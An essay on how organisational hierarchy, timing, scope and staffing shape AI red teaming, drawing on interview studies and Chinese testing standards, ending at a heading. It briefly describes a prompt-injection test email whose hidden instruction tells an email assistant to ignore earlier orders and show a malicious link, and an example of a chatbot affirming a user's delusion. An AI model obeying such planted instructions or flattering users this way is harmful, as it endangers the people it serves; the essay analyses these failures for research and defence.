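# Organisational hierarchy and internal resistance in AI red teaming

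## What an AI red team does and who it answers to

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to learn how it can fail or do harm. The people who attack the system are the red team, and the people who defend or repair it, often the developers who built it, are the blue team. A finding is a harm or weakness that the red team has produced and can describe to others. Companies that make chatbots, image generators and other generative AI now treat red teaming as a normal step in releasing a product. The company that makes the product usually also chooses and pays the red team, reads its reports and decides whether to release the product.

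A red team can find a potential harm without breaking into anything. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team tested a text-to-image generator, a program that draws pictures from written prompts, for gender stereotypes. The testers wrote prompts for everyday scenes without specifying anyone's gender, such as a secretary standing and talking to a seated boss in a conference room. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. If the boss came out as a man in nearly all 50, that would be a finding, because the team could name the prompt, give the count and say whom the pattern might hurt. An ordinary user could have typed the same words with no bad intent.

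People disagree about whether this counts as red teaming. An October 2023 executive order from the Biden administration, since rescinded, defined the practice broadly as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes the most common method as interactive prompting, in which testers type requests to a model and adapt to its responses. A cybersecurity practitioner told them that people in that field get "really salty" when others stretch the term to cover fairness and ethics. The complaint is partly about professional territory, but practitioners with a background in older kinds of red teaming also point out that those teams examined the organisation around a system, including its routines and blind spots, which a person typing prompts seldom does.

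### Why the team was meant to stand apart

The US military coined the term "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in war games. The colour referred to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). Computer-security specialists then borrowed the term for teams that break into their own employer's systems before criminals do.

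Military writers worried early about whom a red team should answer to. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed the usual ways red teams fail. The bureaucracy can "capture" them, or they can give up their own independence by trying to work out what their sponsor wants to hear. They can also become so distant from decision-makers that nobody needs to listen to them. The board therefore asked for both independence from the programme under test and close contact with the people who run it, two aims that are in tension. It also asked senior leaders to protect teams that raise unwelcome issues, which it called "top cover".

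Its best example was a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways an adversary might threaten American missile submarines. The team answered to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management and could order corrections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly advised in 2016 that red teams and intelligence staff should send their work through different approval chains, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*. The U.S. Marine Corps has its red team members report directly to the chief of staff. Even so, in 2021 the Army closed the red teaming school it had founded in 2004 and did not name a successor, according to War on the Rocks.

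### Six steps, and who controls each

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. It describes the red teaming of generative AI as four linked steps: the team guesses what could go wrong, designs tests, attacks the system and proposes repairs. Singh and colleagues also list four steps, from assembling a group of critical thinkers to analysing the evidence. Both lists leave out reporting the findings and deciding about release, the two steps that settle whether the work matters. The Defense Science Board had counted both the team's reporting relationship and the organisation's use of its results as parts of the red teaming process.

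Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, describe a hypothetical assistant that summarises a user's emails. The red team guesses that a scammer might exploit the assistant, so the team writes a test email with a hidden instruction telling it to ignore its earlier orders and show a malicious link. The team then sends the email and watches what the assistant does.

Who controls the first step, guessing the risks, varies considerably. University researchers mostly choose for themselves, using their own expertise or the published literature. In companies, Ren and colleagues found testers taking cues from developers, clients, unusually aggressive users or a manager's checklist. One tester at a social media company received a list of keywords, which his team of four divided among themselves. They discussed only the assigned words, so whoever wrote the list had already guessed the risks for them.

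The red team has more say in designing the tests, sometimes with help from specialists such as psychologists. Even so, company testers usually negotiate their plans with developers and, when they work for a contractor, with the client. The people who will use the product rarely take part.

The red team carries out the attack, but it depends on other people for time and access to the system. A manager who can grant these can usually withdraw them.

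Companies divide the fourth step, proposing repairs, in different ways. At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to develop fixes. Several of the organisations that Ren and colleagues studied do not separate these roles. One tester described a working day of reading about new threats, planning and running attacks, writing a report and sending suggested improvements to the departments concerned. Under either arrangement, a repair gets built only if engineers have time for it, so the person who sets their priorities has more say over whether it happens than whoever proposes it.

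A red team's findings go up the reporting line, the chain of managers through whom its budget and appraisals also pass. The tester writes the report, but these managers control how far it goes and in what form. Two university researchers in the same interviews said that red teamers in settings like theirs often take findings straight to the models' regulators. Companies largely avoid doing this.

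The last step is the decision to launch, delay, change or cancel the product. Many repairs are only partial. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the known defences against hidden instructions, such as cleaning the input before the model reads it, reduce the risk but cannot remove it. Someone, normally a product manager or an executive, therefore has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Occasionally an outsider also has a say. A tester of a virtual make-up and clothing app told Ren and colleagues that early results fell short of what Apple's App Store required for release, which put the company under a lot of pressure. Her colleagues had a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

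### Where the team sits

A red team can sit inside the product group, in a central safety or security group, at a contractor, or outside the company's control. Ren and colleagues interviewed people across most of this range. Five were internal red teamers, three were engineers who doubled as red teamers, and one was a product manager whose duties included red teaming. Two worked for outsourcing firms, one was an external expert, and five were university researchers.

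Testers inside the product group know the system best and can get a small fault fixed by talking to a colleague. They are also likely to share a manager with the people whose work they criticise, and that manager may have promised a launch date. Testers in a central group do not report to that manager. Gillespie and colleagues note that they may belong to a responsible-AI programme, a trust and safety division (which deals with abuse on a platform) or a legal and compliance office. Testers in both groups are employees, so their jobs are secure by the standards of this work, but they may be unable to refuse a request to test something, and a non-disclosure agreement may stop them from raising a concern in public.

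Contractors range from specialist security firms to crowdworkers who do the job in small pieces. Early in its model development, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers to provoke its chatbot into harmful answers. A contractor has no career to protect inside the client's hierarchy, but the client sets the scope of the work and decides whether to hire the contractor again.

Wholly external testers include academics and volunteers, such as the more than 2,000 people who attacked large language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. No product manager appraises them but, as Singh and colleagues observe of public events, they evaluate systems that already exist and have no direct role in shaping those still under development. Invited experts fall between contractors and volunteers. OpenAI brought in more than 50 of them to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023.

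### One company's account

Few companies have described the work of a central AI red team at as much length as Microsoft. The company formally established its team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning systems. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who belong to the team or work with it at Microsoft, recommend starting from a possible real-world harm and working backwards to the ways of causing it. They favour simple attacks over mathematically refined ones because real attackers mostly use simple ones, and they want testers to attack the whole product, including the ordinary software around the model.

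"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" gives little detail about what happened to the findings. Only one of its five case studies ends with a repair. The team found that a video-processing service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video component. A specially made video file could trick the service into reaching internal resources that should be closed to outsiders. The people responsible for the service updated the component and isolated it from the network. The paper reports no product fix in the other four case studies, which cover a model that obeyed harmful instructions written on an image, an automated scam caller, a chatbot talking to users in distress, and an image generator's pictures of a secretary and a boss. It does mention that Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of attack and repair. It doesn't state how many findings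 across the 100 products led to changes, who made the release decisions, or whether a finding ever delayed a launch.

That silence does not prove that nobody acted, since the paper is a set of lessons for other testers and companies have ordinary reasons to keep unrepaired faults private. Still, it is telling that the one completed repair fixed a familiar security hole for which a safe version of the component already existed. The paper explains that such holes are usually reproducible and easy to grade for severity, while harms like stereotyping are subjective and hard to measure. A tester who brings the second kind of finding to a busy product team therefore starts with a weaker case.

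### Decoupling

Organisation theorists use the term "decoupling" for the gap that can open between a safety programme and safety. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but its people don't follow it. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its intended result. The paper argues that scholars have concentrated on policy–practice decoupling, although means–ends decoupling has become more common and more consequential.

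Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military war game, is a red-teaming example of the first form. Its planners billed it as an experiment in which the opposing force would have some freedom of action. According to the Defense Science Board, the organisers orchestrated events so that free play was impossible, and the result was closer to a demonstration. An AI company would do the same if it announced that a red team tests every model and then let some models through untested.

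An example of the second form comes from an external expert whom Ren and colleagues interviewed about a government-built chatbot. He and his colleagues received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce them. They followed the procedure exactly, but if its purpose was to protect users from harm, it could miss any harm that a chatbot can do without using a listed word. This form is harder to spot from outside because every record of the testing will be in order. Bromley and Powell add that where people cannot easily see whether the means serve the end, organisations tend to build more internal structure, reform themselves continually and divert resources from their core goals.

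### Suppression and overruling

Even when a red team does everything right, a product can ship with the fault it found, through either suppression or overruling. Suppression means that someone prevents, withholds or weakens a finding before the decision-makers can judge it. Overruling means that the decision-makers know the full finding and go ahead anyway. The Defense Science Board made a similar distinction when it wrote that leaders must seriously consider a red team's work, but that "this does not imply acceptance".

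If the executive in charge of the image generator reads that it draws nearly every boss as a man, and launches on schedule with a correction planned for the next version, she has overruled the red team. If a manager two levels below her cuts the result from the summary, or tells the team beforehand not to test for gender bias, he has suppressed the finding. Users get the same pictures in both cases, but only an executive who saw the result can explain and answer for launching despite it. Overruling the team may be reckless, but it may also be sensible, since testers can exaggerate a risk and delaying a launch has drawbacks.

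Real cases can be hard to classify as either suppression or overruling. One contractor told Ren and colleagues that his team had paused the sensors feeding an AI weather-prediction system, and that furious leaders then ordered the team to stop its attacks. Those leaders knew about the sensors, so nobody had hidden that finding from them. But their order suppressed any later findings by preventing the team from making them. Whether the leaders also overruled the first finding depends on whether they had the authority to decide on release, which is unclear from the published account.

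## What interviews with testers can and cannot show

Outsiders know about the paused weather sensors only because one contractor described them to a researcher. Companies seldom publish what happens between a test and a launch, so most of the evidence on how hierarchy affects red teaming comes from interviews given afterwards by people who were there. Before relying on their accounts, it helps to know who they were, how the researchers found them and who declined to be interviewed.

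### Seventeen people in China

Ren and colleagues' study, published in November 2025, is the only interview study discussed here that aimed to find out how organisations shape red teaming in practice. They looked for participants on LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked those people to suggest others (snowball recruitment). All 17 participants had dealt directly with harmful AI output. The researchers excluded two other people, who tested AI for textile factories, because their work concerned substandard cloth rather than harm to users.

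The participants were young, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. None had more than four years. Only two were women. Five were university researchers, who had no product of their own to launch.

The researchers tried out their questions in the first two interviews, with testers aged 19 and 20, and then revised the questions. The other 15 interviews lasted 46 minutes on average and ranged from 26 to 102 minutes. The paper reports 17 interviews but leaves the two trial interviews out of several counts. For instance, it reports that 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated testing tools but did not rely on the ones available. The average age it gives, 26, also excludes the trial interviews and would be about 25 with them.

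Two members of the team first worked independently, labelling what people had said in the transcripts with short codes. They then discussed their disagreements and refined the codes, ending up with 266 in 31 categories, from which they drew broader themes. Three themes matter most here. Organisational resistance means that people in the organisation oppose or delay the changes that a finding calls for. Organisational inertia means that testing finds little because habits and working arrangements discourage a hard search. Organisational mediocracy, a term coined in the paper, means fixing only the worst harms, enough to avoid punishment.

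The 266 codes reflect how finely the researchers divided the transcripts, not how often anything happened, and each theme draws on far fewer people. The accounts of resistance come mainly from three: two who worked for outsourcing firms and an engineer at a fashion app. The two main examples of inertia come from a university researcher and an external expert, neither of whom worked for an AI company. The frankest description of mediocracy comes from a single e-commerce tester. These accounts show that such things can happen, but not how common they are. The paper has no section on limitations and doesn't report how many of the 15 interviewees encountered each problem.

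The sample is a little small for the field, but not unusually so. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies that had appeared by August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only nine of the 161 included anyone from Asia, so a study of Chinese testers fills a gap.

The setting also limits how widely the results apply. Government agencies had helped compile the sensitive terms used to test the government-built chatbot, and American testers mostly don't face that kind of pressure. The interviews' findings about compliance may therefore be more specific to China than their findings about bosses who want no trouble before a launch.

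### Other people, other questions

Singh and colleagues also studied red teaming directly, but mainly to learn how people were adapting its methods to generative AI. Their report, which the research institute Data & Society published in February 2025, draws on 26 interviews. The researchers recruited first through their own professional networks and then by snowball sampling, and they offered a $25 gift card per half-hour. Nine interviewees worked only in industry. The others included academics, contracted testers, people with government experience and three community college students who had attacked chatbots at DEF CON. All but one of the interviews took place in 2023, when generative AI chatbots had been in public use for about a year. The researchers write that they did not seek a representative sample.

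The researchers also watched three public events, including a January 2024 test of how chatbots handle election misinformation. Observation is a useful check on what people say they do. But the product manager who will decide what to do about the findings isn't at the public event, so watching it can't show how that decision is made.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets about how they decide what counts as harmful. These datasets are collections of prompts meant to make a language model misbehave. Fifteen participants were PhD students and one was still at high school, so few worked for an employer that planned to release the model they tested. To reduce the risk that participants would remember their work too favourably, the researchers read each person's published work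 beforehand and asked about particular choices in it. This is difficult to do with company testers whose reports are confidential.

Two other studies concern responsible-AI workers, whose job is to raise fairness, ethics or safety problems with product teams. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines whether technology companies practise the ethical principles they publish. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible-AI workers at firms with roughly 6,000 employees or more. Four interviewees worked in machine learning but did not focus on responsible AI. The researchers included them to hear from the people ethics workers have to persuade.

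This study is now best read as a record of past practice. Deng and colleagues find that research published since 2023 describes more specialised roles and more routine procedures than earlier work did, although practitioners still complain of weak support from their organisations.

Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, in *RAI Advocacy* (2025), interviewed 22 people who considered themselves advocates for responsible AI. Only eight had the work in their job descriptions. Six more did it as formal volunteers, and the remaining eight raised problems as they came up. The researchers wanted to catalogue how advocates win colleagues over, and identified 14 ways. Sixteen of the interviewees worked at the same company as two of the researchers. They spoke candidly because they already knew and trusted the research group, but most of the accounts therefore come from one employer. The researchers say they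 do not claim to describe the whole industry.

Responsible-AI workers, like red teamers, bring unwelcome news to product teams they don't control. But a red teamer usually has a prompt and an output that a colleague can check, while a responsible-AI worker may have to argue that a problem is worth looking for at all. So the experience of responsible-AI workers is good evidence of how product teams receive criticism, but weaker evidence of what happens to a documented test result.

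Newer work has not added much on this point. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of a tool that has testers attack a model through invented characters, notes that industry red teaming "competes for time and attention within product release cycles", but it cites four earlier works for this and so does not count as new evidence.

### Who would not talk

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, so fewer than one in six took part. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, some on the advice of company lawyers or out of concern for their privacy, and some without giving a reason. Four of those who agreed would not let the researchers record them.

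Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had similar trouble recruiting from industry. Of the 76 people they invited, 16 worked in industry, and only three of those accepted (about one in five). Of the other 60, 19 accepted (about one in three). The numbers are small, but the lower acceptance rate in industry is what one would expect.

Interviews may understate how bad things can get, because the people who stay silent may have the worst stories. Someone who watched a manager hide a serious fault has probably signed a confidentiality agreement that covers it, and has more to lose by talking than a colleague with a minor grievance.

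But confidentiality covers successes too. An engineer who fixed a dangerous fault before launch may be unable to describe it. Contented employees also have little reason to give an hour to a stranger asking about obstacles. Ali and colleagues told participants they were interested in organisational barriers to ethics work, and Duran and colleagues asked for examples of push-back. Such invitations appeal most to people who have faced these problems.

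The interviews most likely exaggerate how often an ordinary tester meets resistance and also miss the most serious cases. This rests on a guess about motives, since no one has surveyed the people who refused to be interviewed.

Snowball recruitment makes the problem harder to see, because people recommend colleagues and friends, who may share their opinions or have lived through the same incident. Duran and colleagues were struck that interviewees at other companies voiced "eerily similar" concerns, and took this as a sign that they had done enough interviews. They may well be right, but they had also found those interviewees by snowball recruitment, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.

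Even honest interviewees have limited knowledge. Testers can describe what a manager said to them, but they often cannot see what happened to their reports two levels up, and they cannot list the harms they failed to find. People also generalise. Ali and colleagues noticed that their highly educated interviewees liked to offer theories of the whole field, and tried to separate these from first-hand experience.

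The same caution applies to a passage in Ren and colleagues where a tester at an e-commerce platform explains why Microsoft and Baidu can afford to take security seriously. Ren and colleagues use her remarks to support an argument about unequal access to computing power. She may be right, but she was describing companies other than her own.

Researchers have rarely interviewed the people who resist testers' work. Ren and colleagues spoke to one product manager, and Ali and colleagues to four people outside responsible AI. A tester might not know whether a leader stopped an attack to protect a launch date or out of fear that it would damage a service people are using.

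None of these studies counted findings either. If a red team makes 100 findings in a year, its members may give much the same interview whether three or 60 of those findings disappear on the way up the hierarchy, because they will remember even three vividly. Without the total, more interviews cannot distinguish a company with an occasional lapse from one that routinely ignores its testers. To find a rate, researchers would have to compare teams that work under different reporting lines, which none of these studies did. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, only two ran controlled experiments and three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work.

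The biggest gap concerns the laboratories that build the most capable models. Several of the studies conceal employers' names to protect participants, so readers cannot tell how many participants, if any, tested models at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These laboratories may treat their red teams better than a contractor's client in China does, or their lawyers may be better at keeping testers' complaints from becoming public.

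### The case for blaming the method

A sceptic could accept that all of these interviews are honest and still doubt that hierarchy explains much. On this view, red teams miss harms because the method is immature, and would miss them however well they were managed.

Much of the evidence comes from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, in which Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined 104 research papers and six publicly reported exercises, most of them by large AI companies. They found that the stated purpose was often vague, sometimes no more precise than uncovering "harmful" behaviour. Testers recruited from the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Without being ordered to, they tended to go for whatever harm was easy to provoke, and so might leave the harder kinds untested.

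People also disagree about what counts as a harm. Feffer and colleagues distinguish risks that people define and rate differently, such as hate speech, from risks that almost everyone would call a fault, such as leaking private information. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with disputed risks and 19 only with undisputed ones. A product manager who dismisses a tester's report of a disputed harm may be disagreeing with the tester rather than suppressing the report.

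No team can try everything a user might type, so red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, set out this limit, drawing on a workshop with academics, officials and company staff. A report that lists no weaknesses describes only what one group found in one version of a system, under particular conditions.

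Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviews with 22 dataset makers may be the best evidence for doubting that company hierarchy causes the gaps in red teaming. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single exchanges, although a longer conversation can draw out answers that a model refuses to give at first. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. They seldom asked which users a harm would affect, and Ren and colleagues found company testers similarly vague about whom they were protecting. The dataset makers had much the same blind spot without a company hierarchy to cause it, since most were students with no product manager or launch date. Universities have incentives of their own, though, and some participants valued clever techniques over realistic tests.

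*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the attacker instead of human testers. The model received 45 versions of instructions adapted from five real exercises. The attacker and its technique stayed the same, so only the instructions varied. Across 22,500 attacks on five models, the success rate changed with the wording. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than those in between, and instructions that defined harm were associated with fewer successful attacks. Because the attacker was a language model with no boss, office politics cannot explain these differences.

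If the sceptic is right, companies mainly need better tests, and most of CSET's recommendations are for better tests. A company could attack a model with and without its safeguards to see how much they contribute. It could also measure how much the prompts that defeat one version differ from those that defeat the next. CSET would like teams to test whole products where they can, because some faults appear only when a model exchanges data with other services. It also suggests regular retesting, limited trial releases to ordinary users, and published best practices from a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

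Besides method, CSET considers how to make companies want to test well, including through legal liability and narrow rules on matters such as harm to children. It warns that liability may be difficult to apply because the harm from an AI system's output is hard to quantify.

In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues also concede that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it often lack the power to make it happen. All six exercises they examined found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against release. The companies may have fixed the faults or shipped them, but the public reports often gave too little detail to tell which.

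### What would settle it

The argument from method is strong for harms that nobody finds, but much weaker once a team has found one. In the weather case, nobody seems to have doubted that the contractors could pause the sensors, but their leaders still told them to stop.

Method and management are also harder to separate than the sceptic suggests. Feffer, Qian and colleagues showed that instructions matter a great deal, and in a company a manager or client often writes them. The keyword list that limited the social media testers, for example, was both a poor test design and an order from above.

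The two explanations predict different patterns of missing harms. If the method is the cause, the harms that reach users should mostly be subtle, rare or disputed, and an independent team with the same time, access and instructions should miss them too. If hierarchy is the cause, some of them should be blatant, and the harms should cluster where a repair would be expensive or a launch is close.

A company could randomly assign similar products to two kinds of red team, one reporting to the product's own manager and the other to someone with no stake in the launch. If the teams had equal skills, budgets and instructions, any consistent difference in what they reported would come from the reporting line.

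Researchers could also plant known faults in a test version and count how many appear in the testers' logs, in their written report and in the summary that executives read. If a fault never reaches the logs, the cause could be a weak method or organisational inertia, and only the comparison between teams would distinguish the two. If a fault appears in the logs but not in the summary, the testing worked and someone left the result out. That person may have honestly judged the fault to be minor, so the researchers would have to agree on each fault's severity before planting it.

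The easiest study to run would not require an experiment. An outsider would compare the testers' drafts with the versions that reached the people who decide on release, count the findings that were removed or softened, and ask whoever made each change to explain it.

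## How timing, scope and staffing limit what can be found

Managers choose when testing starts, which harms the testers look for, how many testers there are and how closely they work with the developers. Bad choices can cause testers to miss harms, and so have less to report, even if no manager tells them to keep quiet.

### Testing a finished product

In Ren and colleagues' 15 main interviews, 11 people described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Nobody described joining at the design stage. However, five of the interviews were with university researchers, and an academic who attacks a model that is already public can't join earlier, so the count may overstate how often companies choose to test late.

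By the time the software exists, its developers have decided what data to train the model on, which other services it can reach and what it may do without asking anyone. Later work builds on these decisions. An engineer may be able to add a filter in an afternoon if a tester shows that a chatbot uses a slur. But if the tester shows that the chatbot should never have had access to customers' private records, the developers would have to take apart every feature that depends on those records.

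The timing of a test affects which fixes a red team can recommend for an email assistant that a scammer could hijack with a hidden instruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted text may produce any output and reveal any private information in its input. At the design stage, a tester could use this advice to argue against letting one model read both strangers' emails and confidential files. In the final week before release, she can recommend cleaning the input, which lowers the risk, but the assistant will still read both.

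The contractors who paused the weather sensors found a design flaw of this kind. One of them said that his team could break into the underlying systems and that the defenders could not fix the weakness because it lay in the architecture. Late testing can therefore still reveal a design flaw, but it gives people a reason not to look for one, since a discovery would mean rework and a delayed launch. Ren and colleagues write that testing at the end of development often implicitly limits what testers can challenge.

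A test squeezed in before a launch is also likely to be short. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that more capable models have problems that are harder to bring out in a short test, such as those involving long tasks, memory or many AI agents working together. An assistant that remembers past conversations might go wrong only after weeks with the same person, which a test lasting a few days would miss.

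Some testing has to come late because certain faults appear only when the finished parts work together. Late testing is a problem when no earlier testing has been done.

### Lists of banned words

The social media tester whose team of four divided up a keyword list was checking a program that writes comments under users' posts. His job was to make sure that the program never used the words in his quarter of the list. A comment such as "What a lovely day out!" under photographs of a funeral would have passed, because it contained none of those words. The external expert who checked a government-built chatbot against four to five thousand terms ran much the same test on a larger scale.

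Keyword lists take few resources to use, give two testers the same result, and can catch words that a company never wants its product to say. But the presence of a word is a poor guide to whether an answer does harm. One dataset maker told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that keyword matching often flags harmless text and misses harmful text, and he used it only alongside two other methods.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his medicine because his neighbours were tampering with it, and that he can now hear them making plans through the wall. The chatbot replies that his instincts are obviously sharp, that he is right to protect himself, and that he should write down what he hears and let nobody talk him out of it. A program checks the reply against a list of terms about violence and self-harm, finds no match, and passes it. A psychiatrist would see that the chatbot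 had confirmed a delusion and encouraged the man to stay off his medicine. If the chatbot had instead asked whether he was thinking about suicide and given him a helpline number, that better reply would have failed because the word "suicide" is on the list.

The example is invented, but real models have behaved this way. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o against guidelines for human therapists and found that they encouraged delusional thinking, probably because they tend to agree with whatever the user says. The larger and newer models tested did so too. The paper also notes that OpenAI's only content-moderation tags for mental health at the time were "suicide", "self-harm" and "violence". Those tags cover whole topics rather than a list of words, but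 none of them describes the reply to the man with the neighbours.

In China, official guidance encourages testing of this kind. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since November 2025 and sets out 31 types of risk from generative AI. Its reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which companies should update every week. The library has to cover only 17 of the risks, those concerning discrimination or content that violates "socialist core values". Danger to someone's physical or mental health is not one of them. An earlier document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also had a section on keyword libraries.

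Besides keywords, the standard requires companies to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. People must read the answers to at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and at least 90 percent of those answers must be free of every listed risk. But the bank needs only 20 questions about danger to health, and a random half of a 2,000-question bank would contain about ten of those. A chatbot could give a dangerous answer to all ten, answer the other 990 well, and pass with 99 percent.

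In December 2025, CSET reviewed its translations of China's generative AI standards and concluded that the standards reflect the leadership's worry about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also questioned how closely companies rushing to release new models would follow them. A company that did follow them could still learn very little about how its chatbot affects vulnerable people.

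### Borrowed definitions of harm

Testers who have no keyword list may start from a public dataset of hostile prompts and adopt its makers' idea of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that dataset makers had often taken that idea from someone else, as ten of their 22 participants reused existing datasets. Some took prompts from AdvBench, a collection of 500 texts meant to make a model break its own rules. Another used BeaverTails, which sorts harmful questions into 14 categories, and found that most of the more than 100 harmful actions it listed were rewordings of the same few.

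Researchers can compare two attack methods fairly only if they try both on the same prompts, so reusing existing prompts has a scientific purpose. But reuse also repeats earlier omissions, and participants seldom challenged the definitions they had inherited. Those who selected prompts from a dataset also prioritised some harms over others. One chose mostly prompts asking for help with illegal acts, which he considered the "most important and most straightforward", and included fewer about fake celebrity news.

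Automatic filters narrow the range further. One participant used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out hostile prompts from conversations, then kept only those whose answers a second program, Llama Guard, classified as harmful. For the man's message about his neighbours to get into such a dataset, the moderation tool would have had to flag the message and Llama Guard would have had to flag the chatbot's reply. Anything that neither program's designers had thought of would be filtered out before a person saw it.

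People who built datasets from scratch had more freedom, but they had to decide what to leave out. A participant who studied stigma asked people about it and read the literature, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Two others worked from human conversations with models. One fixed 22 categories of risk in advance, while the other looked at what users had tried to make a chatbot do before sorting the attempts into six kinds. Sorting afterwards can reveal harms that nobody expected, but it depends more on the researcher's judgement.

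The makers also paid little attention to where and how people would use a model. Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through all possible prompts for as many successful attacks as possible. That approach makes it easy to overlook differences that matter a great deal to users. One participant asked a model in two languages whether using a mobile phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. The English answer was that it would inevitably ruin his vision, with a sarcastic comment that going blind now would save him trouble later. The Chinese answer was not to worry and to use his phone as much as he liked. A test that counted successful attacks in English would have missed the Chinese answer.

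### Aiming to be second worst

A company may also narrow its testing because it expects no reward for looking further. A tester at an e-commerce platform told Ren and colleagues that her company put shareholders first and would aim to be "the second least" compliant. She said this was because safety violations were common in her industry and regulators were unlikely to single the company out.

Suppose a regulator imposes a $10 million fine on only the worst of ten companies, and moving up one place in the ranking costs a company $1 million in extra testing and repairs. The company in last place saves a net $9 million by moving up one place. The company in ninth place already avoids the fine, so it gains nothing by spending $1 million to reach eighth place or $8 million to reach first.

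Such a rule could still raise standards, but only if the fine is likely. Whenever the last company climbs a place, another becomes last and has the same reason to climb. If the regulator acts one time in 20, the expected fine is $500,000, which is less than the cost of moving up, so even the worst company stays where it is. The tester described something close to this when she said that violations were common and punishment was unlikely.

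A fixed pass mark has a similar weakness. A company that must get 90 percent of answers right has a strong reason to improve from 89 to 90 percent, but no regulatory reason to reach 95.

She also argued that the safest company sacrifices customer experience. This argument has some merit, because a chatbot can be so cautious that it refuses ordinary questions. The Chinese standard therefore limits refusals to 5 percent of the test questions that a model should answer. But a company can also use the argument to avoid finding out how much safety its customers would accept.

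Organisational mediocracy can limit what a company finds as well as what it fixes. A manager who only wants to avoid ranking last has no reason to test for harms that the regulator ignores or that every competitor's product also causes. If a test found such a harm, the company would have a documented problem and no plan to fix it, so it is easier not to order the test.

### Who does the testing, and with what

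In one government project, a red team of six junior testers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. A research institute's red team consisted of four part-time interns.

A blue team can reasonably be larger than a red team, because defenders have to protect everything while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. The difference in seniority is more worrying than the difference in size. The engineers knew the system and had years of experience of how such systems fail, while the juniors had to learn both during the test.

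Ren and colleagues call red teams consistently small. Thirteen of their interviewees gave a team size, ranging from four people to 50, and 11 of the 13 reported 15 or fewer. The figure of 50 can mislead, because the tester who gave it, at the social media company, worked in a group of four and checked a quarter of a list. The paper does not compare team sizes with the size of the products, so it does not show how much each tester had to cover.

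Generative AI gives different answers to the same question, so testers need to ask it many times. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question once in every thousand times, a tester who asks 50 times, as Microsoft's team did with its pictures of bosses and secretaries, has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing that answer (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). To have a 95 percent chance, she must ask about 3,000 times. If she takes a minute to read each answer, that is 50 hours of work on a single question, which could take four part-time interns most of a week.

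Good software can evidently help a small team do a lot. The tester on the government project said he had to flood a model with false information when convincing examples were scarce, so he used ChatGPT to rewrite each one in many ways. The rest of his team took up the method, and he said the red team eventually began to lead the exercises in place of the blue team. But the results still need judging. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models do this well for hate speech and explicit sexual content but less reliably in specialised fields such as medicine, and a team of interns is unlikely to include a doctor who could do it instead.

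Repeated testing also takes computing power. Ren and colleagues argue that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders use their limited processors first to make models more capable, leaving safety testing with what remains. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is largely second-hand, and the paper gives no figures for how any company divides its computing power.

The work can drive people away. One interviewee compared labelling harmful content to sitting through a psychological experiment for an hour or two. At the e-commerce company, men who were uncomfortable checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. Ren and colleagues did not measure whether exhausted testers find less, but when testers leave, the team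 loses what they had learned about the system.

### Too close to the developers

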